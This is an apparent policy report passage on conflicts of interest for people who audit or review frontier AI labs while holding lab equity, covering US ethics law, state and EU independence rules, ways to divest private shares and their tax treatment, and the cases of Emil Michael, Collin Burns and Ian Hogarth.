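All four rules require some response to any amount of private stock, but the responses differ greatly. For a reviewer who judges whether a lab's model is safe, the auditing rule seems the closest match, because outsiders rely on her conclusion and mostly can't check it. But if an auditor owns prohibited shares, a large accounting firm can usually replace her by the next day. Experts on frontier models are much harder to replace, so a ban would be more disruptive in AI than in accounting.

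### Independence rules in the new AI regimes

Illinois has gone furthest in writing an independence rule for AI audits into law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's framework requirements. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest" in the other, and it can't make payment depend on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. California's and New York's frontier AI laws only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

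It is unclear whether the Illinois ban covers shares owned by members of the audit team. The Act requires the auditor to have experience "employing or contracting with individuals" who are experts in frontier safety, which suggests that "auditor" means the firm. On a narrow reading, a firm that owns no stock in a lab could send a team of the lab's former employees who each own $1 million of it, which would defeat much of the rule's purpose. The Act forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, and a team member's shares work much like such a fee because she loses money if a harsh audit lowers their price. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act directs a state agency to issue guidance, so Illinois could settle the question before the first audits. Until then, audit firms would be wise to assume that the ban includes their staff.

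Other audits will start much sooner. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). The auditor or evaluator will assess whether each company's safety controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.

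The accord does not define "independent" and has no rule on equity. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a critical gap, because two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would presumably gain from stricter standards, but the criticism looks right. It also applies to conflicts other than equity. Desai gives the example of a firm assessing controls it helped to design, which is the same problem as a former employee assessing her own tests.

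The companies have promised to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). That leaves little time to agree on a common equity rule. Each company could still put one in its contract with the auditor, and the board committee could ask at its first meeting for a list of the audit team's holdings.

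The EU relies on a general independence requirement. Article 68 of its AI Act sets up a scientific panel that can alert the EU's AI Office to serious risks from general-purpose models. Members must show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models" and publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures for managing conflicts. The article doesn't mention equity. It would be hard to call someone with $1.62 million of a provider's stock independent of it, but it isn't obvious from the wording whether a member with $3,000 of Alphabet shares would qualify as independent.

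The proposal from AVERI co-founder Brundage and colleagues is more specific than any of these. It bars only the lead auditor from holding equity, so an audit could use a conflicted expert's knowledge without putting her in charge. No lab has to follow the proposal, though, and it is more lenient than the SEC's rule, which bans direct investments for the whole team. That probably makes sense while experts are scarce, but a junior team member who runs the most important test may influence the result more than the lead auditor who signs the report.

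### Three assignments for the example reviewer

Suppose a federal agency wants the example reviewer, with her $1.62 million stake, to join a seven-member panel assessing her old lab's next model. The panel's advice will decide whether the lab can release the model on time. Her advice would count as personal and substantial participation even though she is only one member. The review is a particular matter, she knows about her stake, and a delay would have a direct and predictable effect on it. She can't use the exemption for small holdings because the lab is private, and even if it were listed, her stake would be more than a hundred times the limit. Section 208 therefore bars her from taking part unless she gets rid of the stake or receives a waiver.

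She would also fail the auditing standard. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, she could join a private audit team but not lead it. The White House accord would leave the decision to the lab hiring her, which is uncomfortable because the lab might want an auditor who owns its stock.

Now suppose the agency asks her to assess a rival's model. The SEC's rule would generally let an accountant audit a company whose competitor she owned shares in, because the competitor is not the client. Section 208 is stricter. In one example in the regulations, a member of an FDA committee reviewing a new cancer drug owns $20,000 of stock in the company that makes the only similar drug, which would lose sales if the FDA approved the new one. The member can take part only because the stock is listed and worth less than $25,000.

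Frontier models compete in much the same way. If the panel delayed the rival's release, some of the rival's customers might move to her old lab, and a 2% rise in that lab's share price would be worth $34,000 to her. This time she has a reason to be harsh, and a panel could easily mistake her harshness for rigour. Whether section 208 bars her depends on how closely the two labs compete. It probably bars her if they sell the two leading coding models to the same customers. If the rival makes a small model for translating legal documents, any effect on her old lab's value is probably too speculative to bar her.

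The last assignment is **a safety standard that binds every frontier lab**. It has no specific parties, so the impartiality rule's provision on former employers doesn't apply. But the handful of frontier developers is a discrete and identifiable class, much like the trucking companies in the regulations, and a testing requirement that costs each of them money or delays their models would affect the value of her shares. Whether she would gain or lose is less obvious, because a demanding standard might raise her old lab's costs but also keep smaller competitors out of the market. Section 208 covers both gains and losses, so an agency doesn't have to decide which is more likely before it bars her.

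The exemption for special government employees on advisory committees would not help her. It lets them work on general rules that affect their outside employer as one of a class, but it covers interests that come from a job, such as a salary, and not from stock. A current lab employee with no equity could therefore advise on the standard, while someone who left the same lab 14 months ago and kept one private share would need a waiver. Most current lab employees have equity, so in practice the exemption will mostly help academics and people from companies that use AI.

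## Why shares in a private lab cannot be sold on demand

Selling her equity would remove the example reviewer's conflict, but she will probably have to wait until her old lab arranges a sale or goes public. If her $1.62 million were in Alphabet stock, she could sell it within a day. Because the lab is private, she needs its permission and a sale that securities law allows. She also needs actual shares, and her options and RSUs are not shares.

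### Getting the company's consent

The bylaws of many private companies bar shareholders from transferring stock without the board's approval. This lets a company keep out competitors and strangers. It also limits the number of shareholders, which matters because US law requires a company with too many of them to publish accounts much as a listed company does.

Before it listed, Anthropic did not allow its stock to be transferred without board approval. In a notice first published in February and updated in May, Anthropic (2026) warned that any unapproved transfer was void and that it would not recognise the buyer as a stockholder. If a sale only breaks a contract, the buyer may get to keep the shares while the company sues for damages. But if the sale is void, a reviewer who tried to sell still owns her whole stake, and the buyer will want the money back.

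OpenAI has a similar rule, which is still in force. Holders need the company's written consent to transfer shares, whether directly or indirectly. OpenAI also treats an unapproved pledge of shares as void, so a holder can't safely borrow against her shares without permission.

Most startups require board approval for transfers of common stock, often with a right of first refusal, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales*. A right of first refusal lets the company, or sometimes its investors, buy the shares on the terms the seller has already agreed with someone else. If the example reviewer found someone willing to pay $90 a share, her old lab could buy the shares at $90 instead, usually within about a month. She would get the same money either way, but buyers don't like to spend weeks negotiating a deal that someone else can take, so she would probably get fewer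 and lower offers.

If a review panel will appoint a reviewer only after she sells her shares, and she needs the lab's consent to sell, the lab has a say in who reviews it. It could refuse consent to a critic and grant it quickly to someone it expects to be lenient. A panel can reduce this problem by asking for consent for several candidates at once, or by having another remedy ready in case the lab refuses.

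Some holders of old shares may not need the company's consent to sell. Axios noted that under Delaware law, a restriction imposed after someone acquired her shares doesn't bind her unless she accepts it. Anthropic, like many US startups, is a Delaware company. But a former employee might have to go to court to prove that a restriction doesn't bind her, and the review would be over long before she won.

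### Securities law, options and RSUs

Even with the company's consent, a former employee can't sell to just anyone. Shares that staff receive from a private company are generally "restricted securities", which the holder can sell to the public only if the company registers them or an exemption applies. *Shares eligible for future sale*, model prospectus text from the law firm Cooley, names the two usual exemptions, Rules 144 and 701. Under Rule 144, someone who isn't a company insider can generally resell private stock after owning it for a year. Rule 701 lets staff resell stock from a company's pay plans starting 90 days after the company begins public reporting.

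The example reviewer left 14 months ago. If she bought her 10,000 shares while she still worked there, she has met the one-year requirement. She still needs the company's consent, which is harder to get. Ignoring these rules is risky. OpenAI warns that both the buyer and the seller may be liable for an illegal transfer, which may have to be undone.

Her 4,000 options are harder to sell. Option plans rarely let staff transfer options, so she would first have to pay $80,000 to turn them into shares, and might also owe tax. The one-year holding period under Rule 144 would normally start on the day she paid.

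The exercise price is a smaller obstacle for people who joined a successful lab early. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the options held by Anthropic's employees had an average exercise price of $2.91. At that price, an employee would pay $29,100 for 10,000 shares worth $830,000 at the offer price. The tax is likely to matter much more to her than the exercise price.

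She can't sell her 3,000 RSUs, because they don't become shares until the lab is listed or sold, and plans normally forbid staff to transfer them. The lab could waive that condition and give her the shares early, as some companies do for all their staff before a tender offer. If it did this for her alone after hearing about the government panel, an ethics official might well call it an extraordinary payment.

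### Forward contracts and special purpose vehicles

Some former employees have looked for a way around these barriers. A reviewer could sign a forward contract, in which a buyer pays her now for shares she promises to deliver later, or make a similar deal with a special purpose vehicle (SPV). Both seem to solve her problem, since she gets cash and someone else takes on the gains and losses.

Indirect ways of selling shares did not work well at the two leading labs. Anthropic did not let special-purpose vehicles acquire its stock, and it warned investors that forward contracts and tokens sold to the public probably had no value. OpenAI also forbids unauthorised deals of this kind.

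Suppose the reviewer agreed to a forward contract to sell her 10,000 shares at $80 each, without the lab's consent, and received $800,000. If everyone honours the contract, the price of those shares no longer affects her. If the lab successfully challenges it, she may have to return the $800,000 and will still own the shares. If the lab also cancels the shares, she could owe $800,000 and own no shares. Her finances would therefore depend on whether the lab chose to enforce its rules against her, which is arguably a worse conflict than her original one.

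Anthropic's warning at one point listed eight trading platforms as unauthorised, including Forge and Hiive, two of the best known. Both objected, telling Axios that they only handle transfers the company has approved, and Forge said it had asked Anthropic to take its name off the list. By August 2026 the warning named only one firm, Unicorns Exchange, and Anthropic added that removing a name didn't mean it approved of that firm's investments. The platforms' objection seems fair, but if they only handle approved transfers, they can't help a reviewer whose old lab won't approve the sale of her shares.

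Axios doubted that Anthropic would do much to enforce the rule, because the resulting lawsuits could have delayed its listing. It also pointed out that companies can hardly detect an SPV that makes private agreements with authorised shareholders. SpaceX reportedly had many SPVs among its owners and didn't seem to mind. A former employee might therefore expect to get away with an unapproved deal. A panel still shouldn't accept such a deal as resolving the conflict of interest, because it works only as long as the lab doesn't find out or doesn't care.

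### How tender offers work

A tender offer is the usual legitimate way to sell. The company finds buyers or buys the stock itself. It sets the price and the deadline, and decides who can take part and how much each person can sell. It then approves all the transfers together, which deals with both the consent rule and the right of first refusal. US rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days.

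When OpenAI arranged a sale of employee stock to the Japanese investor SoftBank in late 2024, the terms limited who could sell, how much and by when. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reported that SoftBank would pay $210 a share for up to $1.6 billion of stock. Roughly 400 current and former employees, all of whom had received their units more than two years earlier, could each sell up to $10 million of vested stock. They had until 24 December to decide.

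The eligible stock was worth $2 billion, so if everyone had sold as much as they could, $400 million would have had no buyer. OpenAI's rules put this risk on former employees, who could count on selling only $2 million, while current staff could sell the full $10 million whatever happened. The final total was about $1.5 billion, according to the Chinese financial news service 智通财经's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

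The next sale was more than four times as large. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) described the original plan. OpenAI then raised the limit to $10.3 billion and gave holders until the end of September to opt in, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*. They sold $6.6 billion at a $500 billion valuation, as AP News' *OpenAI now worth $500 billion* (2025) confirmed in October.

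More than 600 people sold shares, and about 75 of them reached the individual cap, which OpenAI had raised to $30 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 sold about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. Since the sale came to well under $10.3 billion, former employees probably had little trouble selling up to the cap that year.

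By August 2026 OpenAI had bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees with its own money, at a valuation of $852 billion. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* attributed this to a Bloomberg report. 智通财经 added that preparations had begun after a funding round in March, so the sale took about five months to arrange. When a lab is the buyer, a reviewer who sells receives a large payment from the company she is about to assess. That seems acceptable if she gets the same price and terms as everyone else, but the panel should record it.

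OpenAI used to give former employees worse terms than current staff. In at least two earlier tender offers, former employees could sell only $2 million of stock each, while current staff could sell $10 million, and former employees typically had to wait months longer, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). At the $2 million limit, a former employee with $20 million of stock would have needed ten tender offers to sell it all. OpenAI also excluded former employees who had gone to work for competitors. In June 2024 it gave everyone the same limit and let people at competitors take part, though current staff kept their priority if there weren't enough buyers. A company that decides who may sell can also threaten to exclude its critics, so a panel should read the current rules and not assume they will stay the same.

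The company also decides when to hold tender offers. OpenAI's last three large ones were about ten months apart. Mascarenhas noted in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares* that SpaceX used to hold them twice a year. That schedule would suit a review panel better, since nobody would have to wait much more than six months to sell.

Selling early can be expensive. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) reports that Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion. Staff sold less than buyers reportedly wanted, perhaps because some expected a better price after the listing. In May, investors valued the company at $965 billion. A former employee who sold everything in April to become an independent reviewer would have given up more than half of her shares' May value.

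### What a listing changes

A listing removes most of these barriers. The consent rule normally ends, RSUs that were conditional on the listing turn into shares, and option holders can usually arrange through a broker to pay the exercise price from the sale proceeds. Companies also tend to register the shares in their staff plans, which removes most of the resale limits. The main remaining barrier is the lock-up, customarily 180 days, which the banks running the offering ask for so that insiders don't all sell at once. It usually also forbids hedges such as forward contracts.

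Anthropic's lock-up is more complicated. Its seven co-founders each sold about $280 million of stock in the offering itself, at $83 a share, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Other directors and officers, along with current and former employees and consultants, got an early release on the first trading day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) explains that the company capped this at 10% of the group's locked holdings. More shares become available 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus, subject to further caps and conditions. The final prospectus gives these amounts, according to MarketWatch:

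| Date | Shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, staff group only |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion |
| Over the rest of the year | The remainder, in stages after each earnings report |

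As of 6 December 2026, a typical former Anthropic employee has been able to sell about a tenth of her stake. The rest has lost value, with the shares closing at $81.91 on 24 November, about 16% below their first-day close. MarketWatch's columnist thinks the price may drift lower as more shares come off lock-up.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, is also lifting its lock-up in stages. The first stage came in August, two months after the listing, and more than doubled the number of shares the public could trade, according to Reuters. Another 12.9 billion shares will be released by mid-2027. A former xAI researcher with SpaceX stock may therefore have been able to sell some of it already, but may have to wait until about a year after the listing to sell the rest.

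The review itself can also prevent a sale. If a reviewer learns that a listed lab's new model has failed an important safety test, she cannot legally sell her shares until the public knows. She can avoid this with a 10b5-1 plan, which fixes the dates and amounts of her sales in advance. She has to adopt the plan before she learns anything confidential, and if she isn't a director or officer, she must then wait 30 days before the first sale. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic had considered requiring ordinary employees to sell through such plans. A panel could ask the same of a reviewer who is still selling, and should do so before showing her any test results.

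### When the example reviewer could sell

If the example lab held its last tender offer two months ago, at $85 a share, and keeps to OpenAI's recent pace, the next one would be about eight months away. If the terms were the same as in OpenAI's 2024 sale, the cap wouldn't affect her, because even the $2 million that former staff could count on is more than her whole stake.

If the price were still $85, she could sell her 10,000 shares for $850,000, provided she had held them long enough. Whether she could also sell shares from her options would depend on how the lab applied its two-year rule. In 2024 OpenAI counted from the date it issued the units, but in 2025 sellers had to have held the shares themselves for two years. Under a rule like the 2025 one, shares she bought today by exercising her options wouldn't qualify until late 2028. She would still have 4,000 options and 3,000 RSUs, worth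 $515,000 at the tender price. A 10% fall from $100 would still cost her $70,000.

Suppose instead that the lab lists tomorrow at $100 a share, with a lock-up like Anthropic's that counts her options and RSUs. She could sell 1,700 of her 17,000 units on the first day. The number she could sell over the next 76 days depends on who gets the later releases. If they were spread evenly over the 15.5 billion Anthropic shares under lock-up, every holder could sell about another 8.5%. If they all went to the staff group, the figure would be about 42%, but that is too high because some of the shares belong to Anthropic's business partners. She could therefore sell between about 3,100 and 8,800 units in total, leaving her at least 8,200.

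Her household could keep at most 150 shares at that price and still qualify for the federal exemption for small holdings in a company under review. She probably couldn't sell enough to reach that limit until the last lock-up releases, about a year after the listing. The banks can usually release a holder early, so a panel that needs her sooner could have her ask. The lab would probably hear about the request and might guess why she made it.

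## Removing the stake by sale, gift or surrender

The example reviewer can sell her shares in the lab's next tender offer or back to the lab. If she can't wait for either, she can give the shares to charity or surrender them for nothing. She bought her 10,000 shares for $5 each, and the table compares these options at a price of $100 per share.

| Route | Who must agree | What it costs her | What may remain |
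|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at the next approved window | The lab, which sets the dates and limits | Up to $226,100 in federal tax, and any later rise in the price | Options and RSUs that she can't sell |
| Sale back to the lab | The lab | The same | The same, plus any money the lab still owes her |
| Gift to a charity or donor-advised fund | The lab and the charity | $1 million, less the tax she saves | A say over how the charity spends the money |
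| Surrender | The lab, which has to cancel the shares | $1 million | Nothing |

### Selling the shares and paying the tax

A sale at $100 would give her a gain of $950,000. The top federal rate on shares held for more than a year is 20%, and people with high incomes pay another 3.8% on investment income. At the combined rate of 23.8%, she would owe $226,100 and keep $773,900 of the proceeds. Her federal bill would be slightly lower because part of the gain would fall into a lower bracket, but many states would also tax the gain.

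Joining the panel would cost her less than $226,100, because she would owe tax on the gain whenever she sold. By selling now, she loses the use of the money in the meantime. If the lab's shares and whatever she buys instead both grow by 5% a year, selling now leaves her about $18,000 worse off than selling in two years, and about $108,000 worse off than selling in ten.

The lab's shares might do much better than 5%, as Anthropic's did in the weeks after its April 2026 tender offer. No panel can compensate her for missing that gain without recreating the conflict, because she would still profit when the price rises.

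### Certificates of divestiture

Since 1989, section 1043 of the US Internal Revenue Code, *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, has let some government officials postpone the tax on a sale they make to resolve a conflict of interest. The official first gets a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics, which can issue one if the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules, or if a congressional committee requires the sale as a condition of confirmation. The official then has 60 days from the sale to reinvest the proceeds in US government debt or diversified funds.

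If the example reviewer qualified, sold her shares for $1 million and put all of it into an index fund, she would owe no tax on the sale that year. But for tax purposes, the fund would count as having cost her $50,000, the same as her old shares, so if she later sold it for $1 million, she would owe the same $226,100. If she reinvested only $700,000, she would pay $71,400 in tax now on the $300,000 she kept and postpone the tax on the other $650,000 of gain.

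The office can't issue a certificate for something the official has already sold. In an example in the federal regulation, published on eCFR, a nominee to a Pentagon job is eager to comply and sells her stock right after her Senate hearing. She asks for a certificate once she has started work, and the office has to refuse. Asking for a certificate doesn't extend the deadline for selling, so an official who plans to sell in a tender offer should apply before it opens. Her request goes to her agency's ethics official and must state how many shares she will sell, how she got them and when the duty to sell began.

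The example reviewer must also agree to get rid of everything that creates the conflict, apart from holdings small enough for an exemption. Private shares don't qualify for one, so she couldn't get a certificate for her shares unless she committed to selling or surrendering her options and RSUs as well.

The certificate wouldn't postpone the tax on her options and RSUs, because it covers only capital gains. Since she left the lab more than three months ago, any profit she makes by exercising her options will generally count as ordinary income, like a salary. So will the value of her RSUs when they pay out. At $100 a share, the two come to $620,000, on which she could owe up to $229,400 at the top federal rate of 37%, before payroll taxes. In one of the regulation's examples, a Commerce Department employee can't get a certificate for stock he acquired through options because his gain is ordinary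 income.

The biggest gap for technical reviewers is that special government employees don't qualify for the tax deferral. A full-time official can postpone the whole $226,100 in tax, while an expert who joins a panel for 20 days must pay it that year. Congress may have worried that people would take a few days of government work just for the tax break. But the rule disadvantages the part-time experts whom AI panels most need, and reviewers at audit firms or nonprofits can't defer the tax either. An agency that really expects to need someone for more than 130 days a year could hire her as a regular employee, which would make her eligible.

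### When the lab buys the shares or speeds up vesting

A lab that helps a reviewer get rid of her stake can easily create a new conflict. If it buys shares from all its former employees at $100 each, she gets the same terms as everyone else. But if it offers her alone $120, the extra $200,000 for her 10,000 shares is a gift from the company she is about to review. If the lab pays it because it has heard about her government job, and she receives it before she starts, it will probably count as an extraordinary payment and bar her from the lab's matters for two years, while receiving it after she starts may be a crime.

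Section 209 of title 18 bars executive branch employees from taking pay for their government work from anyone but the government. It also applies to whoever pays them, so the lab could face prosecution too.

The Justice Department considered how this applies to stock units in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026). The government wanted to recruit technology workers for a year or two while they were on unpaid leave from their companies, and it asked whether their RSUs could keep vesting. The office's answer was that they generally could. A payment violates section 209 only if there is "an intentional, direct link" between it and the government work. To decide this, the office considers:

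- whether the company has substantial dealings with the agency;
- whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf;
- whether the company has stated that it is paying for government service;
- whether the circumstances suggest some other motive;
- whether people outside government would get the same payment;
- whether the company calculates the payment on a basis unrelated to government service.

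Most of these factors favor RSUs that vest on a schedule the company set before anyone discussed a government job. The Office of Government Ethics' *Severance Pay and 18 U.S.C. § 209* (1984) similarly advised that one employee's severance pay seemed acceptable, after considering how his former law firm usually treated people who left.

The 2026 opinion is much less reassuring for a technical reviewer, though. It assumes that recruits will stay out of anything affecting their company, which she can't do if her job is to review that company. It also assumes a large listed company with standard pay packages, and doesn't cover start-ups. OpenAI is large but not listed, so the opinion's conclusion may not apply to someone on leave from it.

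Section 209 doesn't apply to special government employees or to unpaid employees, according to archived federal guidance, *Outside Pay for Government Duties*. A part-time panel member could therefore accept the extra $200,000 without violating this statute, although bribery law would still apply if the lab was trying to buy a good review. The panel should forbid such payments itself. It can test for them by checking whether the lab offered the same terms to people who left at about the same time and aren't reviewing anything.

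The ethics agreement of Emil Michael, a technology executive who became the Pentagon's head of research in 2025, shows how the government handles these problems (Office of Government Ethics, 2025). Several companies could speed up the vesting of his equity, but only before he took office. If a company did so, he would stay out of any matter in which that company was a party for two years. The same applied if a company gave him longer to exercise his options. He also held unvested stock in Perplexity, an AI search company, which had the right to buy it back when he resigned. He promised to accept no more than he had paid for it, so that the company couldn't use the price to do him a favour.

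The agreement also covers money that a company still owes. Michael had a share in the profits of Bond Capital, an investment firm, and promised to stay out of matters that would affect its ability or willingness to pay him. The same reasoning applies if a lab buys back the example reviewer's shares in three yearly instalments. She no longer gains when its share price rises, but she still needs it to stay solvent and on good terms with her. The panel should insist on full payment before she starts.

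### Giving the shares away

A gift transfers ownership of the shares, so the lab usually has to approve it as it would a sale. A charity also has to agree to take the shares, and some don't want stock they can't sell. If the reviewer has owned her shares for more than a year and gives them to a public charity, she generally pays no tax on the gain and can deduct the shares' market value from her income. She needs an independent appraisal to claim the deduction for private stock. If someone has already committed to buying the shares when she gives them away, the tax authority may treat the sale as hers.

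She may not be able to use the full deduction, because she can generally apply it against only 30% of her income in a year and carry the rest forward for only five more years. If she earns $300,000 a year, she can deduct at most $90,000 a year, or $540,000 over the six years. The remaining $460,000 of her $1 million gift would not reduce her taxes.

Many people in AI use a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants over time. The charity owns the shares, so a reviewer who donates her stake no longer has a financial interest in the ordinary sense. But if the charity keeps the shares, a 10% fall in the price of a $1 million holding leaves $100,000 less for the causes she cares about. That might matter very little to a reviewer who gave the shares away reluctantly, but the transfer hardly changes the incentives of one who had always planned to donate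 everything. The panel should ask the fund to sell as soon as it can, and should treat the reviewer as having a weaker conflict until then.

Some gifts don't fully remove the conflict of interest. If the reviewer is a trustee or director of the foundation that receives her shares, section 208 treats the foundation's interest as hers. Michael's agreement allowed him to divest by giving assets to charitable trusts, provided that he, his wife and his minor children had no financial interest in what eventually went to charity. Because the trusts would pay income tax on his behalf, he also promised to stay out of matters that might affect their ability to pay it. Section 208 usually wouldn't cover shares given to an adult son or daughter, but a sensible panel wouldn't accept such a gift as removing the conflict.

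### Surrendering the equity

Surrender is usually the fastest route, because nobody has to find a buyer or agree on a price. Michael gave up his vested options in Dray Holdings this way. The reviewer should get the lab to confirm in writing that it has cancelled her equity. A private promise never to exercise her options isn't enough, since she could change her mind after the review.

For shares, surrender is almost always worse than a gift, because she loses the same $1 million without helping a charity. Surrender makes more sense for options and RSUs, which she usually can't sell or give away.

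The example reviewer's options and RSUs are worth $620,000 at $100 a share. Selling her shares at a tender offer and surrendering everything else would remove the conflict, but she would give up more than a third of her stake for what may be a few weeks' work. Few people would agree to that, and those who do may care unusually strongly about the result, which could also bias them.

### Emil Michael's xAI stock

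Before Emil Michael was confirmed as under secretary of defense for research and engineering, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to him to warn of serious conflicts of interest and ask him to recuse himself from some matters. He took the job in May 2025, which put him in charge of the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. By the following February he had engaged with "hundreds of industry partners", according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026).

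In March 2025 Emil Michael disclosed a stake in xAI worth between $500,000 and $1 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, which also gives most of the dates below. He held it through an entity called KQ Partners. In his ethics agreement that month, he committed to divest more than 30 other holdings within 90 days of confirmation, including stock in Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. The agreement mentions neither xAI nor KQ Partners, so the 90-day deadline didn't clearly apply to them, but his general promise to stay out of matters affecting his own finances did.

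Michael owned xAI stock when the Pentagon picked the company's Grok model in July 2025 as one of four commercial AI tools for the military. On 18 December the Office of Government Ethics issued him a certificate of divestiture for his xAI holdings. Four days later the Pentagon announced an agreement to put xAI's models on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, which serves about three million military and civilian staff. He sold the stock on 9 January 2026 for between $5 million and $25 million.

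Some headlines put his profit at $24 million, but the brackets are consistent with any increase from $4 million to $24.5 million over the value he had disclosed. Some of that increase may exist only because the March figure was too low. If he had paid no more than $1 million for the stake, the certificate would have let him postpone at least $952,000 of federal tax.

Richard Painter, formerly an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, thought that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI stock while working on AI. "You would have a very high chance of violating the criminal statute," he said. The Pentagon didn't answer detailed questions, but its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations" and that any claim to the contrary was false.

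The dates alone don't show that Michael broke the law. Section 208 required him to stay out of decisions affecting xAI, and he may have stayed out of both deals. But Parnell didn't say in the statement whether Michael had, and it's hard to see how someone could run the Pentagon's AI policy for seven months without working on matters that affected one of its main suppliers. The certificate makes the timing look worse. The ethics office can issue one only after deciding that a sale is reasonably necessary, so four days before the December agreement it had concluded that he needed to sell.

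Michael may have had good reasons for the delay. Private stock takes time to sell, and selling before the certificate arrived would have cost him the tax deferral. But at least some people could trade xAI shares that month. The husband of Lisa McClain, a senior House Republican, bought between $100,001 and $250,000 of private xAI stock on 15 December, according to Sludge's *GOP Leader's Family Buys xAI Stock Days Before Pentagon Integration* (2026). The public also doesn't know who bought Michael's stake, and a buyer that wants Pentagon contracts could do an official a favour by overpaying.

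If Michael had sold by the end of August 2025, roughly when his 90-day deadline for the other holdings expired, he might have made less money, but nobody could have linked his profit to the December agreement. He instead sold in January, seven weeks before his dispute with Anthropic, an xAI competitor, led President Trump to order federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Critics can reasonably ask whether he was already working on that dispute while he owned xAI stock.

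Michael later sold stock in Perplexity too. His ethics agreement had let him keep it as long as he stayed out of matters affecting his interest in the company, so this sale ended a conflict he had promised to manage by recusal.

### Collin Burns's Anthropic stock

In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. He reportedly gave up Anthropic stock to take the job, which he lost within days.

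Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding. Other accounts describe Burns as already in the post when the department removed him. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

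Burns may have given up a lot of money for a job he barely held, if he held it at all, especially since Anthropic's valuation had more than doubled by May. He couldn't undo the decision, and the next candidate who hears about it will probably be less willing to give up a stake.

An appointing body can avoid much of this by getting every approval it needs before it asks a candidate to give up any of her stake. She can then start work, stay out of matters involving the lab, and divest by a fixed date, perhaps 60 or 90 days later. This order also keeps the certificate available to a full-time federal official, since only current government employees can qualify. If a panel needs her to be free of the conflict on her first day, she could sign a gift or surrender that takes effect only when she starts. That wouldn't protect her if the government removed her a week later, so a candidate with a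 lot to lose might reasonably ask for a minimum term as well.

### Ian Hogarth's AI investments

Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur, had invested in many AI start-ups, including Anthropic, when the UK government chose him in June 2023 to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce had £100 million to spend on AI safety research and later became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models from Anthropic and other labs. Hogarth agreed to sell AI holdings in order to take the job.

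Hogarth's timing was better than Michael's because he made the commitment when he took the post, before the taskforce had tested any models. But someone who agrees to sell private shares still has to find a buyer and get each company's consent. A government that relies on such a promise should also publish the date the last sale is completed. The US system comes close to this by requiring nominees such as Michael to certify, within 90 days of confirmation, that they have complied with their ethics agreements.

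Anyone who sold Anthropic shares in 2023 missed a very large gain, even allowing for dilution from new shares. Investors valued the company at roughly $4 billion that spring, compared with about $1.5 trillion at its November 2026 offer price. Nobody could have known this at the time, and many of the start-ups that investors backed in those years are probably worth nothing now.

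## Why a blind trust rarely works for private shares

Some reviewers won't want to give up that kind of gain, and others will have no way to sell before the panel meets. Either may offer to put the shares in a blind trust, where the reviewer keeps the money but isn't supposed to know how her decisions affect it. This can work for someone with a broad portfolio of listed stocks. If most of a reviewer's wealth is in one private lab, the conflict usually remains until the trustee can sell, and she could generally have sold the shares herself on the same day.

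### How a qualified blind trust works

The US Ethics in Government Act of 1978 created the qualified blind trust. The current rules are in 5 U.S.C. 13104(f), which PolicyRisk's *Contents of Reports* reproduces, and in subpart D of 5 CFR part 2634. An official hands assets to an independent trustee, who decides what to sell and when, and what to buy with the proceeds. The trust is qualified only if the Office of Government Ethics approves the trustee and certifies the trust document before anyone signs it.

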